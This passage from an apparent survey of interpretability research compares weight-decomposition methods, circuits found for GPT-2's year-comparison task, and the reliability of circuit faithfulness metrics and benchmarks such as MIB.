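Yan and colleagues then replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small and compared the result with their sparse-trained model of the same size. Both had about 26.8 million nonzero weights in these layers.

The errors from the separate matrices added up, giving the SWD model a loss of 3.90. Further training of the nonzero entries reduced it to 3.44, almost the same as the sparse-trained model's 3.45. The whole process used 20.6 million tokens, compared with 2.9 billion for sparse training. This lower token count depends on already having a trained GPT-2. After the extra training, the factors no longer simply approximate GPT-2's weights.

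On the year and pronoun tasks, the two models' circuits had roughly similar numbers of edges. The sparse-trained model's circuits failed the necessity test on the Mary and John task and the documentation task, where ablating them hardly reduced performance and sometimes improved it. The SWD circuits passed the test on all four tasks.

The failures are weak evidence against sparse training. Circuits in the sparse-trained model could include only MLP neurons, while SWD circuits could also include units from the attention matrices. Attention heads perform much of the computation for the Mary and John task in the original GPT-2, so the search may have excluded important components. The sparse-trained model also kept about 32% of its weights, compared with 0.1% in OpenAI's sparsest models, and had no limit on how many neurons could be active.

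### Tying weights to activation features

The parts of a weight matrix don't come with meanings, and neither VPD nor SWD requires them to match anything recognisable in the activations. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, learn the two together. Their method, called ASPD, trains a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream and pairs each of its features with one rank-one part. The part is used only when its feature is active. If S is the set of active features, the matrix's output is

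ŷ = Σ_(c in S) u_c (v_c · x)

Training minimises both the error in this output and the autoencoder's own reconstruction error. The first term compares ŷ with the matrix's own output, so the training signal doesn't have to pass through all the later layers, unlike in VPD.

Cao and colleagues decomposed one matrix in each of three models. To measure interpretability, they gave a language model four passages that activated a part and one that didn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. Random guessing would score 0.20. They also removed the parts most closely linked to a chosen output feature and measured how much that feature changed relative to the others. The last three columns show this figure divided by the result of removing random parts, so a score of 1 is no better than random.

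| Method | Odd one out: GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 3 8B | Editing: GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

VPD's parts were close to uninterpretable in the two larger models. But in the 67-million-parameter model, they scored about as well as transcoder features on a similar test when the researchers ignored importances below 0.1. Adding ASPD's local error term to VPD helped only slightly, so the distance from the final predictions can't be the only cause.

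ASPD drops the conditions meant to make VPD faithful. Its parts don't have to add up to the original matrix or withstand ablation in every combination. Cao and colleagues tried adding such terms to a transcoder, which generally made the results worse. They also show that a transcoder is a special case of their method, in which the feature's encoder and the vector v are the same. ASPD may therefore be able to reproduce outputs by a different computation, as a transcoder can, and neither test in the table would detect this.

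The method can nonetheless show which parts of a head's weights do a particular job. After decomposing all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small, Cao and colleagues examined heads that earlier researchers had linked to the Mary and John task. In one head, a query part responds to names and a key part responds to tokens that follow names. Removing this pair from the weights suppressed the head's usual attention pattern.

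### Larger models

None of these researchers decomposed every matrix of a model larger than GPT-2 small. The results on Qwen models with 8 and 27 billion parameters each concern a single matrix, so they don't show whether the errors would stay manageable if hundreds of matrices were replaced together. There is also little evidence that SWD's units are interpretable, since Yan and colleagues showed labels for only six units in their main example, four of them related to numbers or measurements.

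The largest gap is in adversarial robustness. Neither Yan and colleagues nor Cao and colleagues report how well their decompositions hold up when an optimiser chooses the ablations. Bushnaq and colleagues expect bigger models to need a bigger importance network, and deeper models may need more adversarial steps during training.

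## One behaviour examined by several methods

GPT-2 small usually continues "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a two-digit number above 32. GPT-2 is an old model, but researchers have tried most of the methods on this task, so we can compare the results.

The usual score is the probability difference, the total probability of the correct endings minus that of the incorrect ones:

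Σ_(y > s) p_y − Σ_(y ≤ s) p_y

Here, s is the last two digits of the first year and p_y is the probability of the ending y. A model that always answered 99 would score well, so researchers also check how sharply the probabilities rise just after s.

### The circuit found by hand

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, searched for the circuit by hand. On 10,000 prompts with different years and nouns, GPT-2's probability difference was 81.7%. They replaced a component's value on one route at a time, such as the direct route from an MLP to the output, and left its other routes unchanged. The replacement values came from a second prompt whose first year ended in 01. These values push the model towards years soon after 01, most of which are wrong when the first year is 1732.

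The circuit has seven attention heads, in layers 5 to 9, and the MLPs of layers 8 to 11 (GPT-2 small's layers run from 0 to 11). At the final token, the heads attend to "32" and write a vector that raises the score of "32". They pass the first year along without comparing it with anything.

The MLPs compare the years. MLPs 9 and 10 raise the scores of years after the first year, while MLP 11 mostly raises those of the next 50 or so, as if limiting how long the event can last. MLP 8 affects the output mainly through later MLPs. Ablating its direct route to the output lowered performance by 14%, while ablating its routes through other MLPs lowered it by 39%. For MLP 10, ablating the direct route lowered performance by 56%, and ablating the routes through other MLPs lowered it by 16%.

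Most of MLP 10's 3,072 neurons have almost no effect on the task individually. No neuron can do the comparison alone, because each one raises the logits of some years and lowers those of others in a fixed pattern that its activation only scales, while the correct pattern depends on the first year. For example, 30 is a valid ending after 1720 but not after 1740. The ten most important neurons together produce a rough version of the comparison, and including more neurons makes it sharper.

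Ablating everything outside the circuit gave a probability difference of 72.7%. Ablating only the circuit gave −36.6%, which means the model favoured wrong endings. On similar prompts, the circuit kept 98.8% of the performance for "started in the year 1732 and ended in the year 17" and 88.9% for a sentence about a range of prices.

Hanna and colleagues found that GPT-2 also uses this circuit in a case where it gives the wrong answer. When the prompt says that a war ended in 1732 and asks when it started, the model still predicts a later year. They could not tell whether the MLPs compare numbers in a general way or have memorised which years follow which. The heads' outputs place the years in numerical order along a curve, which a general comparison could use, but ablating the directions that contain the curve had little effect.

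### Connections kept by ACDC and Edge Pruning

ACDC, which tests connections one at a time, kept 68, all of them in the hand-found circuit. One path runs from MLP 0 through heads in the middle layers to the late MLPs. To compare the two circuits, Conmy and colleagues had to write the hand-found one as a list of 262 connections. This version of the circuit scored 72% on prompts where the full model scored 84%.

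ACDC's circuit is therefore about a quarter of the size of the one found by hand, but the latter's total of 262 connections depends on which ones are counted. The hand analysis includes connections from all earlier layers to the heads' queries, which determine where the heads attend. Conmy and colleagues counted only those from early MLPs, because the full set would have made up more than half of the list.

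The close match also depends on the settings. The 68 connections come from a run at one threshold, with the probability difference as the measure. Conmy and colleagues then tried many thresholds and calculated how well ACDC separated the hand-found connections from all others. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, ACDC scored 0.853 with the KL divergence but only 0.461 with the probability difference. A method that learns a mask over units scored 0.806 when ablated units took their values from the 01 prompts and 0.163 when they were set to zero. All the runs used the same network, so these differences come from the method.

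Edge Pruning trains a mask over all the connections at once. The circuit that Bhaskar and colleagues drew for this task kept 0.23% of the connections, or about 75, and had a probability difference of 43.7%. They chose a very sparse circuit to keep the diagram readable, and say that denser ones perform better.

The tests were different, so this score is not directly comparable with the hand-found circuit's 72.7%, which looks much better. Bhaskar and colleagues used five sentence templates and counted only the probabilities of the numbers 00 to 99. They also replaced the values of the ablated parts with values from another prompt, chosen at random. Suppose the first year is 1743 and the random prompt has 1780. The ablated parts then push the model towards years after 80, all of which are correct for 1743. If the other prompt had 1701, they would push it mostly towards wrong answers. Random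 prompts are therefore often a more lenient test, and a part can look unnecessary in one test but not in the other.

### Transcoder features

Dunefsky and colleagues first traced a single prompt through transcoders, which replace each MLP with a wider layer of sparse features. The most important paths ran through attention head 1 of layer 9, one of the seven heads in the circuit found by hand, to features in MLP 10. They then ran 100 prompts, one for each starting year from 1700 to 1799, and examined the MLP 10 features whose activations varied most.

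The top three features each respond to a range of years, raising the model's predictions for later years and lowering them for earlier ones. A feature has a fixed pattern of effects, as a neuron does, but it is active only for some values of the first year, so the pattern can be roughly right whenever the feature is active. This makes single features easier to understand than single neurons on this task.

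The connections from MLP 0 features through the same head support this reading. Even when the researchers calculated connection strengths from the weights alone, two-digit numbers were among the tokens associated with the strongest connections. Only 100 of the more than 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary are two-digit numbers.

Dunefsky and colleagues also compared transcoder features with neurons. They ranked both by how much their activations varied over the 100 prompts, kept the top k in MLP 10 and set the others to zero. With fewer than 24 units, features gave a higher probability difference than neurons. A handful of features recovered most of the original model's performance, and it took many more neurons to match them. Adding the 24th feature sharply reduced the probability difference, perhaps because that feature raises all years about equally. The transcoder never quite reached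 the original model's score.

Part of this advantage comes from the network itself, since the hand analysis also found the comparison spread over many neurons. But the test also favours features. Most transcoder features are already zero on any given input, so setting them to zero changes nothing. GPT-2's neurons are rarely exactly zero, so the same ablation disturbs thousands of them. Ranking neurons by how much they vary may also miss the ones that matter most, which Hanna and colleagues had identified by the neurons' effect on the answer.

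*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, studied the task with attribution graphs from a cross-layer transcoder. Each graph covers one prompt, so a graph for 1732 describes how the model handled that year but not how it compares years in general.

Transcoders can also break up an ordered representation into separate features, each for particular inputs, as Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen write in their part of an overview of this research by several organisations. For example, other researchers found evidence that models arrange numbers in a spiral when adding them, while attribution graphs show something closer to a lookup table. The same could be true of years. A sparse dictionary tends to divide a smooth curve into ranges, so we can't tell from the range features whether GPT-2 itself uses ranges.

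### Parts of the weight matrices

Sparse weight decomposition splits a matrix into parts that each read from and write to a limited number of entries. Yan and colleagues applied it to the second matrix in each of the 12 MLPs and ranked the resulting 9,208 parts by attribution on this task. They then looked at the two highest-ranked parts in each of layers 6, 8 and 10.

A language model labelled each part from the passages that activated it most. Four of the six labels concern numbers or measurement, and only one of these mentions years. The other two parts respond to punctuation and to species names.

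This is weak evidence that the method found the mechanism. The passages came from a sample of only 2,048 tokens, and many of the quoted ones describe lobsters and give body lengths, depths and dates. Yan and colleagues don't give labels for randomly chosen parts, so it is unclear whether four out of six is unusual. The highest-ranked of the six is only 32nd overall, and the 31 parts above it, which must all be in other layers, have no labels.

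The method also ranks parts by a different standard from the hand search. Yan and colleagues multiply a part's activation by the gradient, without subtracting its activation on a contrasting prompt. Suppose a part always makes high numbers more likely. If its activation is 2 whatever the first year is, and the gradient is 0.5, it scores 2 × 0.5 = 1. Comparing 1732 with 1701 would give it (2 − 2) × 0.5 = 0. The first score may be reasonable for explaining why the model answers with a high number, but the part has no role in comparing years. This could be one reason why MLP 6, which isn't in the hand-found circuit, appears in the diagram.

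In another test, Yan and colleagues split only the second matrix of MLP 8 into 768 parts, without using any text to fit them. Keeping 256 of the parts preserved 98.6% of the logit difference between correct and incorrect years. But they left MLPs 9 to 11 intact, and those layers do most of the comparing in the circuit found by hand, so this score is weak evidence of how complete the explanation is.

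### Comparing the answers

In the table, scores are probability differences unless the entry says otherwise.

| Method | Size of circuit | Score | Ablated values | What a reader learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search by hand | 7 heads and 4 MLPs | 72.7% (full model: 81.7%) | From a prompt with 01 | Heads pass on the first year, and late MLPs raise the years after it |
| ACDC | 68 connections | – | From a prompt with 01 | Which of these heads and MLPs exchange information |
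| Edge Pruning | About 75 connections | 43.7% | From a random prompt | A small set of connections that does part of the task |
| Transcoder for MLP 10 | Up to 23 features | Higher than the same number of neurons | Zero | Features for ranges of years raise the years that follow |
| Sparse weight decomposition of one MLP 8 matrix | 256 parts | 98.6% of the logit difference | Averages | Little about the comparison itself |

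No two scores in the table are directly comparable, because the tests used different prompts, measures and ablations, and the last two rows each concern a single layer. The hand-found circuit's original score can be compared with the 72% that Conmy and colleagues measured, because both tests used the 01 prompts. Features and neurons can be compared within the experiment by Dunefsky and colleagues, although zero ablation biases the comparison. Yan and colleagues also tested transcoders on the MLP 8 matrix, but those counts can't be combined with those for MLP 10.

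The clearest agreement between the hand search, ACDC and the transcoders is that attention heads carry the first year to late MLPs, which then raise the probability of later years. ACDC adds less support than it seems to, because it used the same prompts and ablated values as the hand search. Dunefsky and colleagues provided more independent support by tracing transcoder features learned from general text, which led them to the same head in layer 9 and the same MLP.

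Even a circuit found by hand is an imperfect standard for judging other methods. Hanna and colleagues' circuit falls short of the full model by 9 percentage points, so a method that finds extra connections may be correcting it. The comparison also depends on what researchers count as a match. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) compares its circuits with ACDC's by checking which attention heads from earlier hand analyses each method recovers. On the year task, a check limited to heads would leave out the MLPs that compare the years.

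## How far the validation tests can be trusted

Researchers report a sufficiency score for nearly every circuit. To calculate one, they choose what to ablate, what to replace it with and how to measure the output. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared seven well-known studies and found that no two had made the same choices. It then rescored three published circuits in several ways.

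### One circuit, many scores

In the original test, the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand for the Mary and John task kept 87% of GPT-2's logit difference between the two names. They described the circuit as a set of connections between attention heads, but tested it by mean-ablating only the heads outside it. This left every connection between the remaining heads in place, including those that weren't part of the circuit.

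When Miller and colleagues ablated all the connections outside the circuit, the average score rose to about 150%, according to their online summary of *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. The isolated circuit favors the right name much more strongly than GPT-2 does, so it matches the model less closely than the original score suggests.

Smaller choices mattered too. Resampling, which takes the replacement values from a single other prompt, gave lower scores than mean ablation. Averaging over more prompts raised the score, and only about four were enough to reproduce the original 87%. The score also depended on whether the ratio was calculated before or after combining the prompts. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Dividing the totals gives 5/5, or 100%, while averaging the two ratios gives (75% + 200%)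 / 2, or about 138%. Some scores on single prompts exceeded 10,000%, so the average can look reasonable even if the circuit behaves nothing like the model on many prompts.

Another of the circuits helps Pythia-2.8B choose which of three sports an athlete plays. With resampling instead of mean ablation, the circuit's accuracy fell to zero. The replacement values came from athletes in other sports, so they pushed the model towards a particular wrong answer. This doesn't refute the original study, whose purpose was only to locate where the model recalls the fact. Ablating the circuit itself destroyed performance with either method.

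The level of ablation can matter even more. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studied how Pythia models copy repeated sequences. It tested a set of connections by keeping either only those connections or, more leniently, every connection that leaves the same heads and MLPs. Accuracy was higher in the lenient test, by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and by 85 in Pythia-1.4B. In GPT-2, the stricter test had given the higher score, but only because the score was a logit difference, which can exceed the full model's.

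Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Under zero ablation, a circuit must include everything the model needs, including whatever makes it output a name at all. Mean ablation over similar sentences leaves that information in place, so the circuit only has to include what the model uses to choose between names. A commenter on their summary objected that a clear enough question always has a correct ablation. Miller and colleagues agreed, since their complaint was that researchers often leave the question unclear.

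### Errors and wrong rankings

A circuit can also score well by being right more often than the model is. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) tested four circuits for the Mary and John task, including the hand-found one. Under mean ablation, they kept at least 97% of the model's correct choices but reproduced only 11–42% of its errors. The hand-found circuit had a sufficiency of 0.956 and reproduced 15% of the errors. An explanation of how the model chooses names should also cover its wrong choices. One circuit for completing Python documentation didn't have this gap, reproducing 69% of the model's errors and 66% of its correct answers.

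Researchers also use these scores to choose between circuits. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) recommends comparing circuits by sufficiency rather than by overlap with hand-found circuits, because two search methods can find circuits that both overlap heavily with a known one, even though one of them reproduces the model's behaviour less well. However, sufficiency can also favour the worse circuit.

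In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of circuits of equal size. They scored each circuit by its KL divergence from the full model, then measured how often it gave the model's own answer on new prompts, or a valid ending on the year task. They first altered known circuits by swapping some of their parts for others. On the year task, the circuit with the lower KL divergence did worse on new prompts in 4% of pairs with resampling, but in 53% with zero ablation, which is no better than chance. In those failures, it was worse by 26 percentage points on average.

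They then compared the outputs of four real search methods on language models. With resampling, the worse circuit scored better in 13–24% of pairs, depending on the method. These mistakes were mostly small, with an average loss of one or two percentage points. Using logit or probability differences instead of KL divergence hardly changed the overall error rate.

They attribute the wrong rankings to ablation, which changes the inputs to the parts that remain, so a circuit can score well because it happens to suit the replacement values. To test this, they restored some of the full model's signals outside the circuits for 100 wrongly ranked pairs. For 96 pairs, they found a restoration that corrected the ranking, both on the prompts used for the search and on new ones. This is good evidence that the wrong rankings depend on the replacement values. But they tried up to 50 restorations per pair,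 and a similar search might also overturn some correct rankings. Their check on new prompts also relied on resampling, so it doesn't directly show which circuit is closer to the model's mechanism.

One practical response is to report several scores. The software library *CircuitKIT* (2026) reports results for several kinds of ablation separately and measures whether a search finds the same circuit on different samples of the data.

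### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Studies test circuits differently, so their scores are hard to compare. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) provides a benchmark with a fixed set of prompts, contrasting prompts and scoring rules. Its four tasks are the Mary and John task, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours stated in the prompt, and school science questions. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and a small model trained to contain a known circuit.

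In the circuit track, each method has to provide circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the connections upwards. If f(k) is the sufficiency of the circuit that keeps a share k of the connections, the two scores are

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

CPR (circuit performance ratio) is higher when circuits do the task better, while CMD (circuit-model distance) rises with any difference from the full model, so 0 is best. Suppose sufficiency rises in a straight line from 0 to 1.5 at half the connections, then falls to 1 for the full model. Approximating the areas from these three points gives a CPR of 1, the same as for a method whose circuits all match the model, but a CMD of 0.5. Such overshoots can be large. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), a feature circuit scored 3.48 on one kind of ambiguous sentence.

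The table gives CMD for three combinations of task and model. The last column shows how well each method separated the known circuit's connections from all others, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

| Method | GPT-2, names | Qwen, names | Qwen, colours | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random connections | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
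| Integrated gradients, varying inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients, varying activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| Ablating each connection separately | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |

Attribution with integrated gradients did best overall, and the learned mask was competitive on names. Ablating each connection separately measures its effect exactly, yet it did badly in Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest this is because the method was so slow that they used fewer prompts, and because the effect of removing one connection doesn't predict the effect of removing many together.

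These scores depend little on circuits small enough for a person to read, because both integrals count each percentage point of size equally. Suppose a method's circuits did nothing with 1% of the connections or fewer, but matched the model perfectly with 2% or more. Its CMD would be only about 0.014. In GPT-2 small, 1% is already about 320 connections. Small circuits can fail badly. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* reports sufficiency for 59 attribution-patching circuits that kept 5% of the model, each tested on the kind of data used to find it. Seventeen scored below 0.3, and four did no better than the fully ablated model.

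In 2025, three teams entered the circuit track of a shared task based on the benchmark. Arad and colleagues report that the best method depended on which score was used. Averaging a learned mask with three kinds of attribution raised CPR on GPT-2's name task to 2.43, compared with 1.85 for integrated gradients, but a CPR that high also means the circuits score higher than the full model. Another entry raised CPR on Llama's colour questions from 1.05 to 1.22, but its CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for integrated gradients. These results are from November 2025, and the organisers kept the leaderboard open to new entries.

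### Distributed alignment search

The benchmark's other track tests whether a method can find one step of a proposed algorithm, such as deciding whether to carry a one in addition. The researchers run the model on "17+25" and replace part of an activation vector with its value from "30+47", where there is nothing to carry. If that part represents the carry, the answer should change from 42 to 32. The score is the share of such swaps that give the predicted answer.

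Distributed alignment search learns which part to swap. If h_b is the vector on the original prompt and h_c the vector on the other one, the swapped vector is

h' = h_b + Rᵀ(R h_c − R h_b)

The rows of R are learned directions of length 1, at right angles to one another. For example, suppose R has the single row (0.6, 0.8), with h_b = (1, 2) and h_c = (5, 4). The components of h_b and h_c along this direction are 2.2 and 6.2. The swap replaces 2.2 with 6.2 by adding 4 × (0.6, 0.8) to h_b, giving (3.4, 5.2), and leaves everything perpendicular to the direction unchanged. Training adjusts R so that the model's answers after each swap match the proposed algorithm's predictions.

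Mueller and colleagues compared this method with masks that select either entries of the vector or sparse autoencoder features. They also added questions about cities. These are the percentages of successful swaps in Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers:

| Step to locate | Distributed alignment search | Vector entries | Autoencoder features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the answer, science questions | 74 | 69 | 55 | 47 |
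| Position of the answer, colour questions | 77 | 66 | 58 | 46 |
| A city's continent | 75 | 68 | 64 | 53 |
| A city's country | 58 | 53 | 50 | 47 |
| Carrying a one | 54 | 47 | 38 | 35 |

Distributed alignment search was expected to do well because it is the only method that learns its directions from the proposed algorithm. Comparing autoencoder features with vector entries is fairer because both masks were trained on the same swaps, and the features did no better than the entries. Mueller and colleagues call the vector entries neurons, but most of these tests used the residual stream, so the result doesn't concern MLP neurons. The low scores for carrying may mean that the model adds in some other way.

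One team in the shared task improved distributed alignment search by adding nonlinear functions, which raised the success rate for a city's country in Llama from 58% to 70%. Arad and colleagues warn that a nonlinear method that is flexible enough can find almost any variable, even one the model doesn't use, so the gain needs further checks.

### Networks with planted circuits

A known circuit allows a more direct test. The Tracr compiler turns a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer, so researchers know every step of the computation. Even then, which circuit counts as correct depends on the ablation method.

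Conmy and colleagues tested three search methods on models compiled from known programs. The searches missed parts that carry only position information, because resampling leaves that information unchanged. But Conmy and colleagues graded the methods against the connections needed under zero ablation, which destroys position information. Miller and colleagues instead graded them against the connections needed under resampling, and also made all three methods select connections directly. All three then scored perfectly on both programs tested.

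InterpBench is a set of small models trained to follow specified circuits, so their weights are somewhat more realistic than those of compiled models. Geng and colleagues altered the planted circuits and checked whether the originals still had better KL scores. On one task with zero ablation, the altered circuit scored better in 72% of comparisons. In those cases, the altered circuits gave the model's answer 61 percentage points less often than the planted one. This is clearly a failure of the KL score, because the researchers knew the correct circuit.

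Success on planted circuits is weaker evidence of how well a method works on ordinary language models. Ablating each connection separately was the best method on the names task in GPT-2 but did worse than random selection on the benchmark's known circuit. Wrong rankings were also about half as common on InterpBench as on the pretrained models (9% versus 18% with resampling), although the tasks and circuits differed. A planted circuit tests whether a method can find one specified mechanism, but a pretrained model may spread a computation over redundant parts.

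### When many explanations pass

Even a correct test may not identify a single explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained tiny networks on logical functions and checked every circuit they could. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to do this:

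(a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)

(a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)

The researchers found 85 circuits that reproduced the network perfectly. On average, each had about 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates. They also proposed two algorithms in advance and looked for neurons that could represent each algorithm's intermediate steps. 159 ways of matching neurons to steps passed every swap test, including matches for both algorithms.

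The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer to about 910,000 in those with five. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, but neither that nor preferring the simplest explanation narrowed it to one. Some of the circuits probably differ only in parts that do nothing, and an explanation of XOR has to match only four input combinations. But the 159 matches had passed a stricter test than most published circuits undergo, since the swaps also checked the intermediate steps.

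Two different circuits in a language model may reflect the same mechanism, so a difference between circuits isn't enough to infer separate mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues searched for copying circuits with tokens of different frequencies. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for different frequencies shared 37% of their combined connections, about the same as the 39% shared by circuits from repeated searches at one frequency. When they added the connections found for only one frequency to those shared by all, the additions helped on other frequencies 97% as much as on the original one. Their tests did detect the difference when they trained small transformers to use two different rules.

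Statistical tests can show whether a circuit's score could be due to chance. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) turns three requirements into formal tests: the circuit should preserve the model's performance, contain all the information critical to the task and be as small as possible. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that each of their 75 circuits did better than 100 random circuits with the same number of connections. If a circuit would beat only 90% of all random circuits, the probability of 100 wins in a row would be 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. But random circuits are easy to beat, and Bayat Makou and colleagues report that many published circuits fail strict tests of both sufficiency and necessity.

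### Does an explanation have to be unique?

A pragmatic reply is that an explanation only needs to predict how the model responds to interventions and new inputs. Méloux and colleagues use a dispute about distributed alignment search as an example. Makelov and colleagues had warned that swapping activations along a learned direction can activate a dormant pathway, one that the model doesn't normally use. Suppose an activation vector has two entries. The first is 1 or −1, depending on some variable, and the second is always 0. Later layers use only the second. If the learned direction is (0.71, 0.71), replacing the component of (−1, 0) along that direction with that of (1, 0) gives (0, 1). The second entry is now 1, so the output changes, even though the variable doesn't normally affect it. Wu and colleagues replied that the method's explanations still predict and control the model's behaviour.

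That is enough for someone who only wants to control the model with the same swaps, but in this example the explanation would be wrong about what the model does without them. The pragmatic standard is therefore reasonable if researchers state which interventions and inputs an explanation should cover, and test it on cases they didn't use to find it. Explanations that agree on all those cases can differ elsewhere without causing practical problems.

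### What each kind of evidence can rule out

The table ranks the evidence from weakest to strongest. It leaves out planted circuits because they test a method rather than an explanation of a particular model.

| Evidence | What it can rule out | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency with one kind of ablation | The circuit can't do the task in that test | The search may have built a new mechanism |
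| Doing better than random circuits or partly frozen autoencoders | The score is due to chance or an easy measure | A wrong explanation can still beat a random one |
| Similar results with several ablations, on single prompts and on the model's errors | The score depends on one setting or on averaging | Other circuits may do equally well |
| Necessity, with other abilities left intact | The model can do the task as well without the circuit | The circuit's parts may work differently than proposed |
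| Surviving ablations that an optimiser chose to do the most damage | Supposedly unimportant parts matter in the combinations it tried | The remaining parts may have no clear meaning |
| Correct predictions after swapping intermediate values on new inputs | Algorithms that predict different results for those swaps | The swaps may use a dormant pathway |
| Correctly predicting an unexpected error in the unaltered model | Most explanations that merely fit the original examples | Details that don't affect the prediction |

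The order of the tests isn't strict, since a precise swap test can be more informative than a vague prediction about errors. But an error such as the sparse model's miscounting of brackets in long lists occurs without any ablation, so the replacement values used in ablation can't have caused it.
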